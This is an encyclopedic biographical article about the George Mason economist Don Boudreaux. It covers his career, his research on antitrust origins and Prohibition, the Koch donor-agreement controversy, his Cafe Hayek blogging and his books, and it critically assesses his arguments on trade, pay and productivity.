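# Don Boudreaux: economist, Cafe Hayek blogger and free-market columnist

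## How did Boudreaux become an economist, and what kind of economist is he?

Donald J. Boudreaux (born 1958) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He argues for free trade and lightly regulated markets in academic papers and, since 2004, on the blog Cafe Hayek. He traces his career to one class he took at eighteen.

### The class of January 1977

Boudreaux grew up in a working-class family near New Orleans. His father was a pipe fitter at the local shipyard and his mother was a secretary there, according to America's Future's *The Making of a Mentor* (2011), a profile in a series on libertarian professors. He expected to work at the yard, Avondale, too, but his mother made him promise to spend a year in college first. He enrolled at Nicholls State University in Thibodaux, Louisiana, and after one semester tried to get out of the promise. According to *The Economics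 of Change*, an article in Nicholls State's magazine, the compromise was that he would attend classes on Mondays and Wednesdays and work at the shipyard on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Michele Francois's course in the principles of microeconomics fit that schedule.

That winter was bitterly cold, and natural gas was short across the country. Driving to school one January morning, Boudreaux heard a news report about an elderly couple in Buffalo, New York, who had died of cold in an unheated house. He tells the story in a piece that the economist David Henderson reproduced on Econlib, and adds that he got his driver's license in 1973, shortly before the gasoline lines began. Francois drew a supply-and-demand graph on the blackboard, added a price ceiling, and told the class that the ceiling was why fuel was short. In *Two Passings*, a Cafe Hayek post he wrote when she died in 2014, Boudreaux calls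 her explanation the closest thing he has had to "a born-again moment".

He dates that lesson to January 17, 1977. But in the 2011 profile, January 17 is the first day of the course, and he places the graph in "maybe the third or fourth class". Both versions come from him, more than thirty years later.

A price ceiling is a legal maximum price. As an invented example of what Francois drew, suppose that drivers and gas stations in a town settle on $1.00 a gallon, and that for every ten-cent drop in price, drivers want 100 more gallons a day and stations offer 150 fewer.

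| Price per gallon | Gallons drivers want | Gallons stations offer | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (market price) | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| $0.90 | 1,100 | 850 | 250 |
| $0.80 (ceiling) | 1,200 | 700 | 500 |

A ceiling above $1.00 would change nothing. At 80 cents, drivers want 500 gallons more than they can buy, and the 700 gallons on sale go to whoever arrives first. By the same arithmetic, drivers would pay up to $1.30 for the last of those 700 gallons. Someone who pays 80 cents at the pump may therefore spend another 50 cents' worth of time per gallon waiting in line, making the full cost of gasoline higher than without the ceiling.

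Boudreaux makes this last point in a 2001 mock petition to two senators, which an energy blog reprinted as *Energy Price Caps, Please* (2020). He asks them to cap energy prices so that economics teachers will again have shortages to use as examples. He writes that when he began teaching in 1982, his students all remembered the lines caused by shortages.

Arab producers cut their oil exports in the autumn of 1973, and gasoline would have become scarcer and more expensive under any price rules. The price ceiling is why drivers had to wait in line for it.

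People disagree about how much an economist can do with such a simple graph. In *The Role of the Economic Scholar in Highly Politicized Society*, a speech he gave at sixty-four, Boudreaux said that a well-taught first course contains ninety percent of all worthwhile economics. He was answering critics such as the law professor James Kwak, who had written of "the curse of ECON 101". Kwak's criticism has some merit. Where one employer dominates a local labor market, for instance, a legal minimum wage can raise pay without reducing employment, and a student who knows only the graph above would predict otherwise. Boudreaux replies that advanced courses too often teach people to forget the first one. He teaches beginners as if they will never take another economics class, and he uses stories, as Francois did.

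### Degrees and first posts

Francois introduced him to the writings of Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French advocate of free trade, and to a colleague, Bill Field, whom Boudreaux still calls his greatest mentor. Boudreaux earned a BA at Nicholls in 1980, then a master's degree at New York University and a doctorate at Auburn University in Alabama in 1986.

His thesis is titled "Contracting, Organization, and Monetary Instability: Studies in the Theory of the Firm". The theory of the firm tries to explain why, if markets coordinate people so well, so many of them work under a manager inside a company when the owner could buy each task by contract. Unstable money is relevant because unpredictable inflation makes the real value of fixed contract payments uncertain, so a company may prefer to do the work itself.

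George Mason University's page *Donald J Boudreaux* lists him as an assistant professor there from 1985 to 1989. According to the 2011 profile, he took that job after graduating from Auburn, but by the university's dates he started about a year before he received the degree. He then studied law at the University of Virginia, graduated in 1992, and went to Clemson University in South Carolina as an associate professor of legal studies and economics. He spent the spring of 1996 as a visiting fellow at Cornell Law School. In 1997 he gave up tenure at Clemson to run the Foundation for Economic Education, and four years later he returned to George Mason as chair of economics.

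### The traditions he works in

The Austrian school of economics, associated with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, treats markets as a process by which people discover and use scattered knowledge. No official knows how badly a stranger wants copper or how hard it has become to mine, but the price of copper reflects both well enough for a manufacturer to act on. On the first day of his own course, Boudreaux tells the story of "I, Pencil", whose point is that no one person knows how to make a pencil from scratch. Austrians also expect markets to contain many mistakes at any given moment, and they see each mistake as a chance for whoever can correct it to profit.

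Public choice is the study of politics with the tools of economics, on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as buyers and sellers do. Field introduced Boudreaux to it in his junior year with a monograph by James Buchanan and Richard Wagner on John Maynard Keynes. Keynesians advise governments to run deficits in a slump and balance the budget when times are good. Buchanan and Wagner replied that elected politicians gain from running deficits in good times as well as bad, so they will follow the first half of the advice and ignore the second. Boudreaux writes in an Econlib column that he still finds this argument indisputable. After the monograph, he found graduate school disappointing, most of it "dreary modeling of static relationships".

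Boudreaux's posts at Clemson and Cornell were in law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. Scholars in this field ask how a rule will change people's behavior and whether the change leaves society richer.

The idea he leans on most when he writes about trade is older than any of these schools. Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task at a lower cost in other output given up than someone else, even someone better at every task. Boudreaux, in *Comparative Advantage*, an encyclopedia entry, puts two people on an island:

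| In a month of full-time work | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas only | 100 bunches | 50 bunches |
| Fish only | 200 fish | 50 fish |

Ann is better at both tasks, but she gives up two fish for each bunch of bananas she gathers, while Bob gives up only one. If each splits the month evenly between the tasks, Ann has 50 bunches and 100 fish, and Bob has 25 bunches and 25 fish. If Bob instead gathers bananas all month, and Ann gathers only 25 bunches and catches 150 fish, she can trade him 37 fish for 25 bunches. Both then have as many bananas as before, but Ann has 13 more fish and Bob has 12 more.

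In a later essay for the Cato Institute, Boudreaux explains how a worker's comparative advantage can grow even if he learns nothing new. A radiologist who is also a fine carpenter could build a deck in one month, at a cost of $20,000 in lost pay. A bookkeeper next door would need two months but would give up only $14,000, so the radiologist should hire him. If she gets better at radiology and her pay rises, the bookkeeper's comparative advantage at carpentry grows. Boudreaux says the bookkeeper will "possibly, but not necessarily" earn more as a result, depending on how many customers compete for him.

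### Cattle, butchers and the first antitrust laws

Antitrust laws forbid companies to monopolize a market or fix prices together. In *The Protectionist Roots of Antitrust* (1993), Boudreaux and Thomas DiLorenzo, then an economics professor at Loyola College in Baltimore, argued that the first such laws protected producers from cheaper rivals. The usual account is that big firms were taking over the American economy in the 1880s and Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to protect consumers. Boudreaux and DiLorenzo looked at the states, several of which had passed antitrust laws before Congress did, and examined in detail Missouri, whose law dates from 1889.

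If monopolists had taken hold of Missouri farming, they reasoned, the prices of farm goods should have risen, or output fallen, or farmers' own costs gone up. They found the reverse. The value of a Missouri cow fell 28.8 percent between 1884 and 1889, that of a hog about 19 percent in six years, and the price of wheat by about a third over a decade. Nationally, the supply of cattle grew by about half during the 1880s. Railroad rates and farm mortgage rates fell too. (The paper gives the national drop in cattle prices, from $5.69 to $3.86 per hundredweight, as 15 percent. It is 32 percent, so the slip understates their case.)

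Boudreaux and DiLorenzo say butchers and ranchers wanted the law. Gustavus Swift, a Chicago meat packer, had developed a refrigerated railroad car that made it cheap to slaughter cattle in one place and ship the beef. Four Chicago packers were soon underselling local butchers, and the price of beef tenderloin fell nearly 38 percent between 1883 and 1889. Butchers formed a national association in St. Louis in 1886 to fight the trade, and ranchers complained of a "beef trust". In 1889 delegates from states in the region drafted a model law against combinations that "increase or reduce the price" of goods. Boudreaux and DiLorenzo emphasize the word "reduce", since a law meant to protect shoppers would have no reason to forbid price cuts.

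Defenders of such laws had an answer at the time in the 1890 report of a Senate committee under George Vest of Missouri. The committee said that a few packers controlled the cattle markets, paid ranchers too little, and did not pass all of the saving on to consumers. An economist would now call that buyer power, and "reduce the price" describes it as well as it describes cheap beef. The committee had no direct proof of collusion and inferred it from the low prices. Reviewing a later version of the research in Reason's *Antitrust Busters*, Henderson conceded that falling cattle prices alone would be consistent with packers holding down what they paid, but argued that rising output would not.

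Henderson's reply supports Boudreaux but doesn't settle the question. Ranchers might have raised more cattle because the country was growing, even while packers paid them less than a competitive price. Boudreaux and DiLorenzo also set up their test in real terms, adjusted for inflation or deflation, but their livestock figures seem to be unadjusted dollar values. They say themselves that most prices in Missouri fell during that decade.

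The legal scholar Robert Bork, who wanted judges to enforce antitrust law for the benefit of consumers, had concluded from the debates in Congress in a 1966 paper that the Sherman Act was meant to protect consumers. Evidence about butchers in Missouri is at best indirect evidence of what Congress intended. A law's origins also don't determine whether it does any good now.

Boudreaux has kept to his account of butchers and ranchers, repeating it in his *Notes for Donald J. Boudreaux's address in Moscow on 14 September 2010*. The *Notes* also say that the economist George Stigler looked for groups that wanted more competition and found none. The 1993 paper describes Stigler's work differently. It says he also tested whether small businesses wanted protection from larger, more efficient rivals, an idea close to Boudreaux's own, and found little support for that either.

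### Prohibition as a tax question

Boudreaux met Adam Pritchard in law school, and in Cafe Hayek's *On Formally Amending Constitutions* (2018) he says that *Rewriting the Constitution* (1993) is perhaps the joint article he is proudest of. In it, Boudreaux and Pritchard asked when an interest group will seek a constitutional amendment rather than an ordinary law. An amendment is much harder to win, because it needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-fourths of the states, but it is also much harder to repeal. They predicted that a group will seek an amendment if it cannot expect to stay organized for long, or if its opponents are weak today but likely to grow stronger.

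Prohibition is their most striking case. The campaign against alcohol could not count on staying united, so it needed a constitutional amendment. Congress depended heavily on liquor taxes until the new income tax could replace them. Income-tax receipts rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918. Congress proposed the ban in December 1917, two months after passing the law that produced the 1918 increase. Then the Depression cut income-tax receipts from $2.41 billion in 1930 to $750 million in 1933, and Congress moved to end the ban. By 1936 liquor taxes were bringing in $505.5 million a year.

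The timing fits well. They also quote a leader of the repeal fight in the House, who said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten years longer without the revenue argument. But two episodes are too few to separate the effect of the wish for revenue from that of public weariness with the ban, an explanation they concede has "some validity". Their method is harder to accept elsewhere in the article, where they treat the amendments that ended slavery and gave Black men the vote as the Republican Party's attempt to lock in future support. They say they question only the motive, not whether the amendments were right. But they assume from the start that everyone in politics acts from self-interest, so they could hardly have found another motive.

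Boudreaux's politics go further than these papers require. In the 2011 profile he called himself a "philosophical anarchist": he thinks society would be better off with private law, police and fire services, though he does not think it sensible to abolish the state in a day. Here he disagrees with Buchanan, who saw government as a kind of exchange in which people agree to live under common rules, and who held that social order must rest on deliberately designed rules. Boudreaux believes that order can emerge without a designer. He told the same interviewer that he stays out of party politics and is growing more radical with age.

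## What has he run, and which institutions support his work?

### The Foundation for Economic Education, 1997–2001

In 1997, Boudreaux left Clemson to become president of the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a nonprofit that promotes free-market ideas. Leonard Read, who wrote "I, Pencil", founded FEE in 1946.

Boudreaux got his first experience of running something like a business at FEE, according to a profile from America's Future. He hired and fired people, drew up a budget and raised money. The profile attributes his departure in 2001 to a longing for academic work. That is the profile's wording, not his, but it fits the job he took next.

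### Chair of economics, 2001–2009

According to George Mason University, Boudreaux chaired its economics department from August 2001 to August 2009. He told America's Future that the job was "a nice mix of two worlds". An ordinary tenured professor, he said, has "really nothing to do but teach classes", while a chair also makes budgets, sorts out personnel problems and raises money. He was still raising money for the department in 2011.

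The department is known for free-market economics and for two Nobel Prizes. James Buchanan won in 1986, and Vernon Smith, who tests economic theories with laboratory experiments, shared the prize in 2002, a year after moving to George Mason. Boudreaux took over the department only in August 2001, so he probably deserves little credit for Smith's move. Peter Leeson, who had earned his doctorate at George Mason, joined the faculty in 2007 as the BB&T Professor for the Study of Capitalism, a post named after a bank.

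Nineteen current and retired members of the department, including Boudreaux, later signed a declaration of what they think a department should be. Klein, in *Statement of Commitment to Academic Freedom and to Intellectual Merit*, names Boudreaux as one of the people significantly involved in writing the declaration. The signers want every department to be independent enough to "dare to be different", and to hire on merit without pressure from university administrators. They do not mention pressure from donors. They object in particular to universities that require diversity statements from job applicants.

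### His other posts, and which are current

George Mason names Boudreaux as a former director of the Center for Study of Public Choice, which Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock founded and which moved to the university in 1983. The university gives no dates for his directorship, but he probably took it on after his years as chair, because George Mason University's *Dr. Donald J. Boudreaux's Biographical Sketch*, which also dates from after August 2009, leaves it out. The university's wording suggests that he was director before 2001, but this is unlikely because he spent 1989 to 2001 in law school, at Clemson and at FEE, and was a junior professor before that.

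The Mercatus Center is a free-market research organization at George Mason, though legally separate from it. Boudreaux is a senior fellow in its F. A. Hayek Program and holds its Martha and Nelson Getchell Chair for the Study of Free Market Capitalism. He also sits on Mercatus's board, so he shares responsibility for an organization that supports his own work.

His other affiliations are looser. He is an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market group in Massachusetts, listed him as an associate senior research fellow in April 2024. In about 2021, on George Mason University's *Donald Boudreaux* page, he called his weekly AIER column his main work apart from teaching and public speaking. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, listed him as a senior fellow on its *Donald Boudreaux*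 page in 2024.

| Organization | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FEE | President, 1997–2001 | Ended |
| George Mason economics department | Chair, 2001–2009 | Ended; still a professor in October 2026 |
| Center for Study of Public Choice | Director, dates uncertain | Ended; on its faculty list in 2025 |
| Mercatus Center | Senior fellow, board member, Getchell Chair (by May 2018) | Current in October 2026 |
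| Cato Institute | Adjunct scholar | Current in October 2026 |
| AIER | Associate senior research fellow | Listed in April 2024; uncertain now |
| Fraser Institute | Senior fellow | Listed in 2024; uncertain now |

The October 2026 entries are based on his biography from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which lists the Cato post but not the AIER or Fraser fellowship. Mercatus also lists recent articles by him in The Daily Economy, AIER's online publication, so he still writes for the institute, whatever his title. Older biographies need checking, since the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, still lists him as president of FEE on its *Dr. Donald Boudreaux* page.

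### Teaching as inoculation

Boudreaux told America's Future that his goal in teaching beginners is "to inoculate" them against common and dangerous economic errors, not to create libertarians. When a politician promises cheap gasoline by law, for example, a student who has drawn the price-ceiling graph will know that a price cap can cause a shortage.

The medical comparison works only if the teacher and the critics agree on what counts as a disease. Few economists would defend the idea that one country's gain from trade must be another's loss. But economists are divided over the minimum wage, so a course that treated support for it as an infection would be taking a side, and beginners would be the least able to notice.

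According to *Distinguished Economics Mason Professor*, a 2012 George Mason University profile, Boudreaux went beyond the first course to teach undergraduates industrial organization and international economic policy, and graduate students public choice and economics for lawyers. He also gave seminars to high school students across Northern Virginia. The university credits him with supervising thirteen doctoral students between 2007 and 2025. One of them, Ninos Malek, wrote his 2010 thesis partly on how discussing ethics in class affects students' knowledge of economics and their political philosophy.

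### What donors got for their money

Charles Koch, an industrialist who pays for libertarian research and campaigns, has been one of George Mason's largest donors. The New York Times estimated Koch gifts to the university at $50 million between 2005 and 2015, a figure Econlib repeats. In April 2018 the university released agreements under which Koch and others had paid for professorships at Mercatus. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that Samantha Parsons, a former student who had joined the campaign group UnKoch My Campus, obtained them with a freedom-of-information request. UnKoch My Campus' *Koch Foundation Contracts and Proposals* lists ten agreements, dated from 1990 to 2011, and Koch was a party to three of them.

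The donors' role grew over time. Under the George Mason University Foundation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1990), two Koch foundations each gave $250,000 for a chair in international economics and together picked one of the five members of the committee that would nominate any later holder. By 2007 donors were picking two of the five, according to terms quoted in Scofield's *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (2018). The other three were the head of Mercatus, the chair of the professor's department, and a colleague the department chair chose. The committee decided by majority vote.

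Simkovic (2018), in *When do donor influence and ideology undermine academic integrity?*, explains why two seats gave the donors more influence than the number suggests. The donors' members needed only one more vote to approve a candidate they favored, and a candidate they opposed needed all three of the other votes. The department also had two seats, so if it disagreed with the donors, the head of Mercatus would cast the deciding vote.

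Three members of the committee, chosen by Mercatus, then formed an advisory board that could assess the professor's performance and recommend taking the professorship away. Several contracts also required the holder to be "qualified and committed to" free-market principles. This requirement seems worse than the committee seats. Donors often choose the subject of a chair, but here the professor had to accept the donor's conclusions before starting work.

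Seven of the ten agreements date from Boudreaux's time as chair of economics, one from 2003 and six from 2007. The 2007 terms gave the department chair a committee seat, but neither CBS News nor Scofield names Boudreaux or reports how any chair used the seat. The Getchell Chair is not among the ten.

Ángel Cabrera, then the university's president, wrote to the faculty that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence I expect". He added that donors had never controlled academic decisions, and that all but the earliest agreements left the final say on appointments to the university's procedures. Only one agreement, from 2011, was still active, and the donor agreed to cancel it and let the university spend the remaining $67,935 as it liked. UnKoch My Campus' *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed* reproduces Cabrera's e-mails in full.

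In the Koch Foundation's *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, Hardin (2018) went further, saying it was inaccurate to report that donors had a say in hiring or firing. The committees could not appoint faculty by themselves, and losing a professorship is not the same as losing a job. But donors did have a say in hiring, because people they picked voted on who would get the grant money, and Hardin also said the grants had helped the university hire professors. The foundation told CBS News that its newer agreements contain no such terms. It had given the economics department another $5 million that March to hire three people.

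A university committee then reviewed about 300 active agreements that paid for faculty posts and marked 29 for further discussion. It "did not find any egregious practices" (Deriso 2018, *Transparency Trainwreck*), but student activists rejected that conclusion. UnKoch My Campus adds in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee left out Mercatus and other legally separate centers. Boudreaux's chair is at Mercatus, so the review did not establish how donors' money reaches him.

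Some people at the university saw little to worry about. According to Bacon's Rebellion's *Faculties, Not Donors, Drive University Hires*, Steven Pearlstein, a Washington Post columnist who teaches there, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that every large gift changes a university's priorities. A $10 million gift for engineering, for example, is money the humanities do not get. The Econlib article puts the Koch money at about 1 percent of George Mason's budget over the decade. That small share is only partly reassuring, because much of the money went to economics, law and their affiliated centers.

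Boudreaux answered the critics in *More on GMU Economics* (2018), a letter to the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that they assumed "without evidence" that he and his colleagues would sell their opinions. He added that people on the left often accuse free-market economists of thinking that only money motivates anyone, yet now could imagine no other motive for the Kochs or the professors they supported.

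He is surely right about himself. He had been a libertarian since he was eighteen, long before any of this money could have reached him. But donors who can help choose a professor don't need to change his mind. Simkovic asked senior people at Mercatus and George Mason to name one economically progressive scholar who had held a Mercatus chair, and none could. The department leaned toward free markets before most of these agreements existed, which may be why the donors chose it, so their money cannot explain the whole pattern. The money could still have kept the pattern going, and public choice economists would ask about this kind of incentive in a government agency.

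In another note, which Econlib summarizes, Boudreaux asked critics to judge the department by ordinary academic standards. This is a better argument than the letter's. Leeson, for example, later became North American editor of the academic journal *Public Choice*. A good record shows that the professors deserved their posts, but not who else would have been hired under different rules.

### The dispute over *Democracy in Chains*

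Boudreaux had already spent the summer of 2017 arguing about Koch money and George Mason. In *Democracy in Chains*, published that June, the Duke University historian Nancy MacLean claimed that Buchanan had supplied the ideas for a secretive, Koch-funded campaign to stop democratic majorities from taxing and regulating the rich. She calls Buchanan "the man who started it all" (quoted in U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2017). She also traced his thinking to Southern defenders of slavery and segregation, above all Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina.

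Boudreaux replied in a series of posts on Cafe Hayek. FEE's *An in-depth look at the criticisms of Nancy MacLean's book* summarizes several of them alongside dozens of other responses. Boudreaux once ran FEE. The survey's author, a lawyer who says he has never taken Koch money, thinks MacLean's book is very bad but doesn't always side with Boudreaux.

MacLean and Boudreaux disagreed about a memo in which Buchanan mentioned a "gravy train". MacLean took this to mean Koch's funding of universities, while Boudreaux said Buchanan meant money for new scholars. The lawyer saw no important difference, since both kinds of money would pay for libertarian research, and judging by his summary, he seems right.

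Boudreaux made a better argument about Calhoun. Calhoun wanted each major interest in the country to be able to block ordinary laws, while Buchanan sought unanimous agreement on the constitution, meaning the rules for making laws. Under Buchanan's approach, everyone might agree in advance that a bare majority can set taxes, and a region that later lost the vote would have to pay. Under Calhoun's, that region could veto the tax. Boudreaux added that Calhoun thought of politics in terms of groups and Buchanan in terms of individuals, and the lawyer found support for this in the same article that MacLean cites to connect the two men.

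This is a strong objection to tracing the ideas back to Calhoun, but it doesn't answer all of MacLean's complaint. If a constitution limits taxes and can be changed only by near-unanimous consent, a minority can keep the limit in place against the wishes of most voters. People who disagree about democracy can disagree about whether that protects people or shackles them, and invoking Calhoun does little to resolve the dispute.

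When another critic accused MacLean of inventing a quotation from Buchanan, Boudreaux said her wording was an adequate paraphrase.

Vanberg reports in *Duke professor Georg Vanberg on 'Democracy in Chains'* that MacLean responded to her critics in general by saying they were taking part in a coordinated "right-wing" attack on her work. Public Seminar's *The Controversy Over Democracy in Chains* (2017) defended her differently, saying the critics had not properly engaged with her main arguments.

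Boudreaux had a stake in the dispute. He taught in Buchanan's department, and in 2021 he and Randall Holcombe published *The Essential James Buchanan*. But the charge of a right-wing campaign does not fit everyone who objected. Critics who wanted the left to have better strategies wrote, in a reply on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that MacLean had seriously misunderstood both Buchanan and public choice.

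## What does he write, how much, and for whom?

### Cafe Hayek

Boudreaux answered MacLean on Cafe Hayek because he does most of his public writing there, though the blog was not his idea. When someone first told him in 2003 that he should blog, he did not know what the word meant and thought it sounded "vaguely icky", he recalled in *Early blogging days* (2011), a column for the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review. Russ Roberts, then a fellow economist at George Mason, talked him into it and thought of the name. Roberts opened the blog on April 13, 2004, with a post on Cuban cars, and wrote the first eleven posts. Boudreaux's first post appeared on April 19.

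In a twentieth-anniversary post on Cafe Hayek (2024), Boudreaux wrote that the blog had been his alone for several years. He counted 20,983 posts as of April 27, 2024, of which he had written 18,843 and Roberts 2,140. He averaged about 2.6 posts a day over the twenty years. An earlier Cafe Hayek post, *Happy Anniversary Us!*, gives the total after ten years, so the two decades can be compared.

| Period | Posts by both men | Posts per day |
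|---|---|---|
| April 2004 to April 2014 | 8,597 | 2.4 |
| April 2014 to April 2024 | 12,386 | 3.4 |

If Roberts wrote all his posts in the first decade, Boudreaux's pace nearly doubled, from 1.8 posts a day to 3.4. At the later rate, the blog would have passed 24,000 posts in the autumn of 2026. Some of the posts are reprints of Boudreaux's old newspaper articles.

The blog earns nothing directly. Boudreaux briefly ran advertisements, but they brought in only about $100 a month and he found them distracting. He says blogging has brought him speaking engagements, many of them paid, and some of his closest friends. He writes mostly for people willing to try thinking like an economist, and he especially likes hearing from students. In his most popular post, from February 2016, he claims that most ordinary Americans were by then richer than John D. Rockefeller had been in 1916.

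### Letters to the editor and Econ 101

Boudreaux sums up the blog's theme as "ECON 101 is vital and too-little appreciated", the view he defended against Kwak in his speech on the economic scholar. The journalist Ezra Klein had joked that nothing is more dangerous than a person who has just taken a first economics class. Boudreaux replied in the same speech that someone who has never taken one is more dangerous.

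His main example in the speech was President Biden's order to cancel student loans. He argued that the borrowers' gain is easy to see, while the cost to everyone else is spread so thinly that they may not notice it. He added that lenders who fear another cancellation will lend less to future students. The first two points are sound, but the one about lenders is weaker. The federal government makes most American student loans and doesn't worry about being repaid, which a student would need to know as well as the principle.

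The letters to the editor that Boudreaux posts on Cafe Hayek apply such principles in a few paragraphs. He typically takes someone's claim, applies a principle to it, and draws a consequence that person would find absurd or embarrassing. In a 2018 letter about Koch money, for example, he answers the critics' charge with the principle that people have motives other than money, and points out that the critics make the mistake they blame on economists. Another letter, which the Free State Foundation reproduced, ends by stating the principle: "Markets identify and correct mistakes more quickly than do governments".

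He argues the same way in conversation. In a June 2026 article in Reason, the television journalist John Stossel asked him about a Minnesota legislator who wanted to study the benefits of shoplifting because some people might rely on it. Boudreaux proposed studying the benefits of pickpocketing, armed robbery and burglary too, since "those people get income from that". He added that shoplifting makes grocery stores more expensive to run, so poor families pay more for food.

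The joke works because the legislator's stated reason, that somebody gains, applies equally to robbery. But a study of who steals food, and why, might be useful to someone who wants less shoplifting. Boudreaux's method is good at exposing a bad reason for a policy, but it doesn't rule out a better one, and a short letter leaves no room to look for one.

### Newspaper columns and op-eds

Boudreaux's newspaper work reaches people who would never look for an economics blog. His 2011 Tribune-Review column on the early days of Cafe Hayek consists largely of five posts from 2004, four of them by Roberts. In one, Roberts responds to Ross Perot's remark that it is better to make computer chips than potato chips. Roberts argues that a country without the skills to make computer chips would become poorer by making them, just as he, at five feet six, would become poorer if he took up basketball for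 the high pay. In his own post, Boudreaux quotes the country singer Hank Williams on minding your own business.

He won the Coolidge Prize for Journalism in 2014. During the pandemic he used his AIER column to argue against Covid lockdowns. The column now appears in The Daily Economy.

He has often defended things in the Wall Street Journal that most readers dislike. In 2009 he argued that the law should allow insider trading, in which people buy or sell a company's shares using information the public lacks. If executives who know of a hidden problem can sell, the share price falls sooner, and outsiders are less likely to overpay. In 2017 he defended "price gouging" after disasters. A ban on raising the price of bottled water after a hurricane is a price ceiling, which on Francois's graph leads to empty shelves.

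He has also written there about living standards. In a 2013 op-ed, which he reprinted in *Boudreaux and Perry on the Myth of a Stagnant Middle Class* (2023), he and the economist Mark Perry disputed the claim that the American middle class had made no progress since the 1970s. They reported that household spending on basics such as food, housing and utilities had fallen from 53 percent of disposable income in 1950 to 32 percent. But this comparison starts in 1950, and the people they were answering don't deny that Americans became much richer between then and the 1970s. Including those years makes the later progress look larger than it was.

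### Books

Boudreaux's books are mostly for general readers. They include *Globalization* (2007); *Hypocrites and Half-Wits* (2012), which draws on Cafe Hayek; and *The Essential Hayek* (2015), an introduction for the Fraser Institute.

He wrote *The Triumph of Economic Freedom* (2025) with Phil Gramm, a former economics professor and Republican senator from Texas. They argue that capitalism has made ordinary people far richer, yet Americans have responded to repeated economic upheavals by giving government a larger role. In their view, people accept this because they have learned a false history. The book examines seven "myths" on subjects from the Industrial Revolution through the Great Depression to the 2008 financial crisis. For each, they describe the common belief, ask why it has lasted, and dispute it with statistics.

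One of the myths is that rising incomes at the top leave less for everyone else. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Triumph of Economic Freedom* (2025) describes a talk in which Gramm answered this with the example of Elon Musk. He said that households at every income level can benefit from Musk's products as innovation and competition lower prices. This is a fair reply to the claim that one person's fortune must come at other people's expense. It applies less well to a fortune that depends on a monopoly or a government favor, and it doesn't address how fast other people's pay has grown.

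Gramm also has a personal stake in the book's defense of markets against blame for the 2008 crisis. As chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, he co-wrote a 1999 law that let commercial banks, investment banks and insurers combine, and some critics blame that law for the crisis.

*The Triumph of Economic Freedom* has at least one admirer outside the free-market movement. Lawrence Summers, Treasury secretary under President Clinton, wrote in an endorsement on a bookseller's page that it "makes a strong case" against the economic history taught in schools and colleges. Gramm and Boudreaux were finalists for the 2026 Hayek Book Prize, which went to Sean McMeekin's history of communism, according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2026). George Mason University lists a National Review article announcing that the two men had won the Liberty Fund Prize for advancing economic liberty.

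### Has pay kept up with productivity?

In March 2014 Boudreaux and Liya Palagashvili, then a graduate student at George Mason, wrote a Wall Street Journal op-ed disputing the widely repeated claim that productivity has risen much faster than pay since the 1970s. Productivity is the value of what workers produce in an average hour. In the op-ed, which the Hoover Institution republished, they attribute the apparent gap to two measurement errors.

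Some comparisons leave out benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions, which grew from about 10 percent of a typical employee's pay to about 19 percent in forty years. Others adjust pay for inflation with the Consumer Price Index (CPI) but output with the GDP deflator, which covers everything the country produces. From 1970 to 2006 the CPI rose 4.3 percent a year and the deflator 3.8 percent. That half-point difference compounds to about 19 percent over the period.

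An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that over forty years consumer prices rise to 3.6 times their old level, while the prices of everything the country produces rise to 3 times theirs.

| Per hour of work | Start | Forty years later | Growth after consumer-price inflation | Growth after output-price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $18 | $72 | 11% | 33% |
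| Wages and benefits | $20 | $90 | 25% | 50% |
| Output | $40 | $180 | 25% | 50% |

Wages adjusted for consumer prices grew 11 percent, while output adjusted for output prices grew 50 percent. Counting benefits and using the same price index for both removes the gap, whichever index is used.

Boudreaux and Palagashvili cite several economists, including Martin Feldstein of Harvard, who made these corrections and found that pay and productivity had moved together. They also argue that this is to be expected, because if a worker produces more than she is paid for, another employer can profit by offering her higher pay.

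But all of these figures are averages. Suppose the $20 in the example is the average for five workers, four who earn $15 and one who earns $40. Forty years later the four earn $54 and the fifth earns $234. The average is now $90, so it has kept up with productivity exactly. But the four workers' pay has risen 260 percent, the same as consumer prices, so they can buy no more than before.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, says that something like this happened. In 2015 it answered critics of its figures in *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay*. The paper's pay figures in the table below all include benefits. The median is the pay of the worker in the middle.

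| Measure, per hour | Growth, 1973–2014 |
|---|---|
| Productivity | 72.2% |
| Average pay, adjusted with output prices | 63.3% |
| Average pay, adjusted with consumer prices | 42.5% |
| Median pay, adjusted with consumer prices | 8.7% |

EPI's own numbers largely support Boudreaux and Palagashvili on average pay. Adjusted with output prices, average pay had grown 43.8 percent by 2000, slightly more than productivity, which had grown 41.6 percent. A large and lasting gap opened only after that.

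They do much worse on the typical worker. Adjusting median pay with output prices too raises its growth from 8.7 percent to about 25 percent, still far below 72 percent. EPI attributes 59 percent of the gap between median pay and productivity to growing inequality among employees, 12 percent to a shift of income from employees to owners of capital, and 30 percent to the difference between the price indexes.

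The two sides also disagree about what that difference means. Boudreaux and Palagashvili say the CPI overstates inflation, which would mean workers are better off than it suggests. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) says consumer goods really did become more expensive relative to goods such as machine tools, which workers don't buy. Both can be partly true. EPI's later update, *Growing inequalities reflecting growing employer power have generated a productivity pay gap*, valued productivity at consumer prices as well and still found a widening gap.

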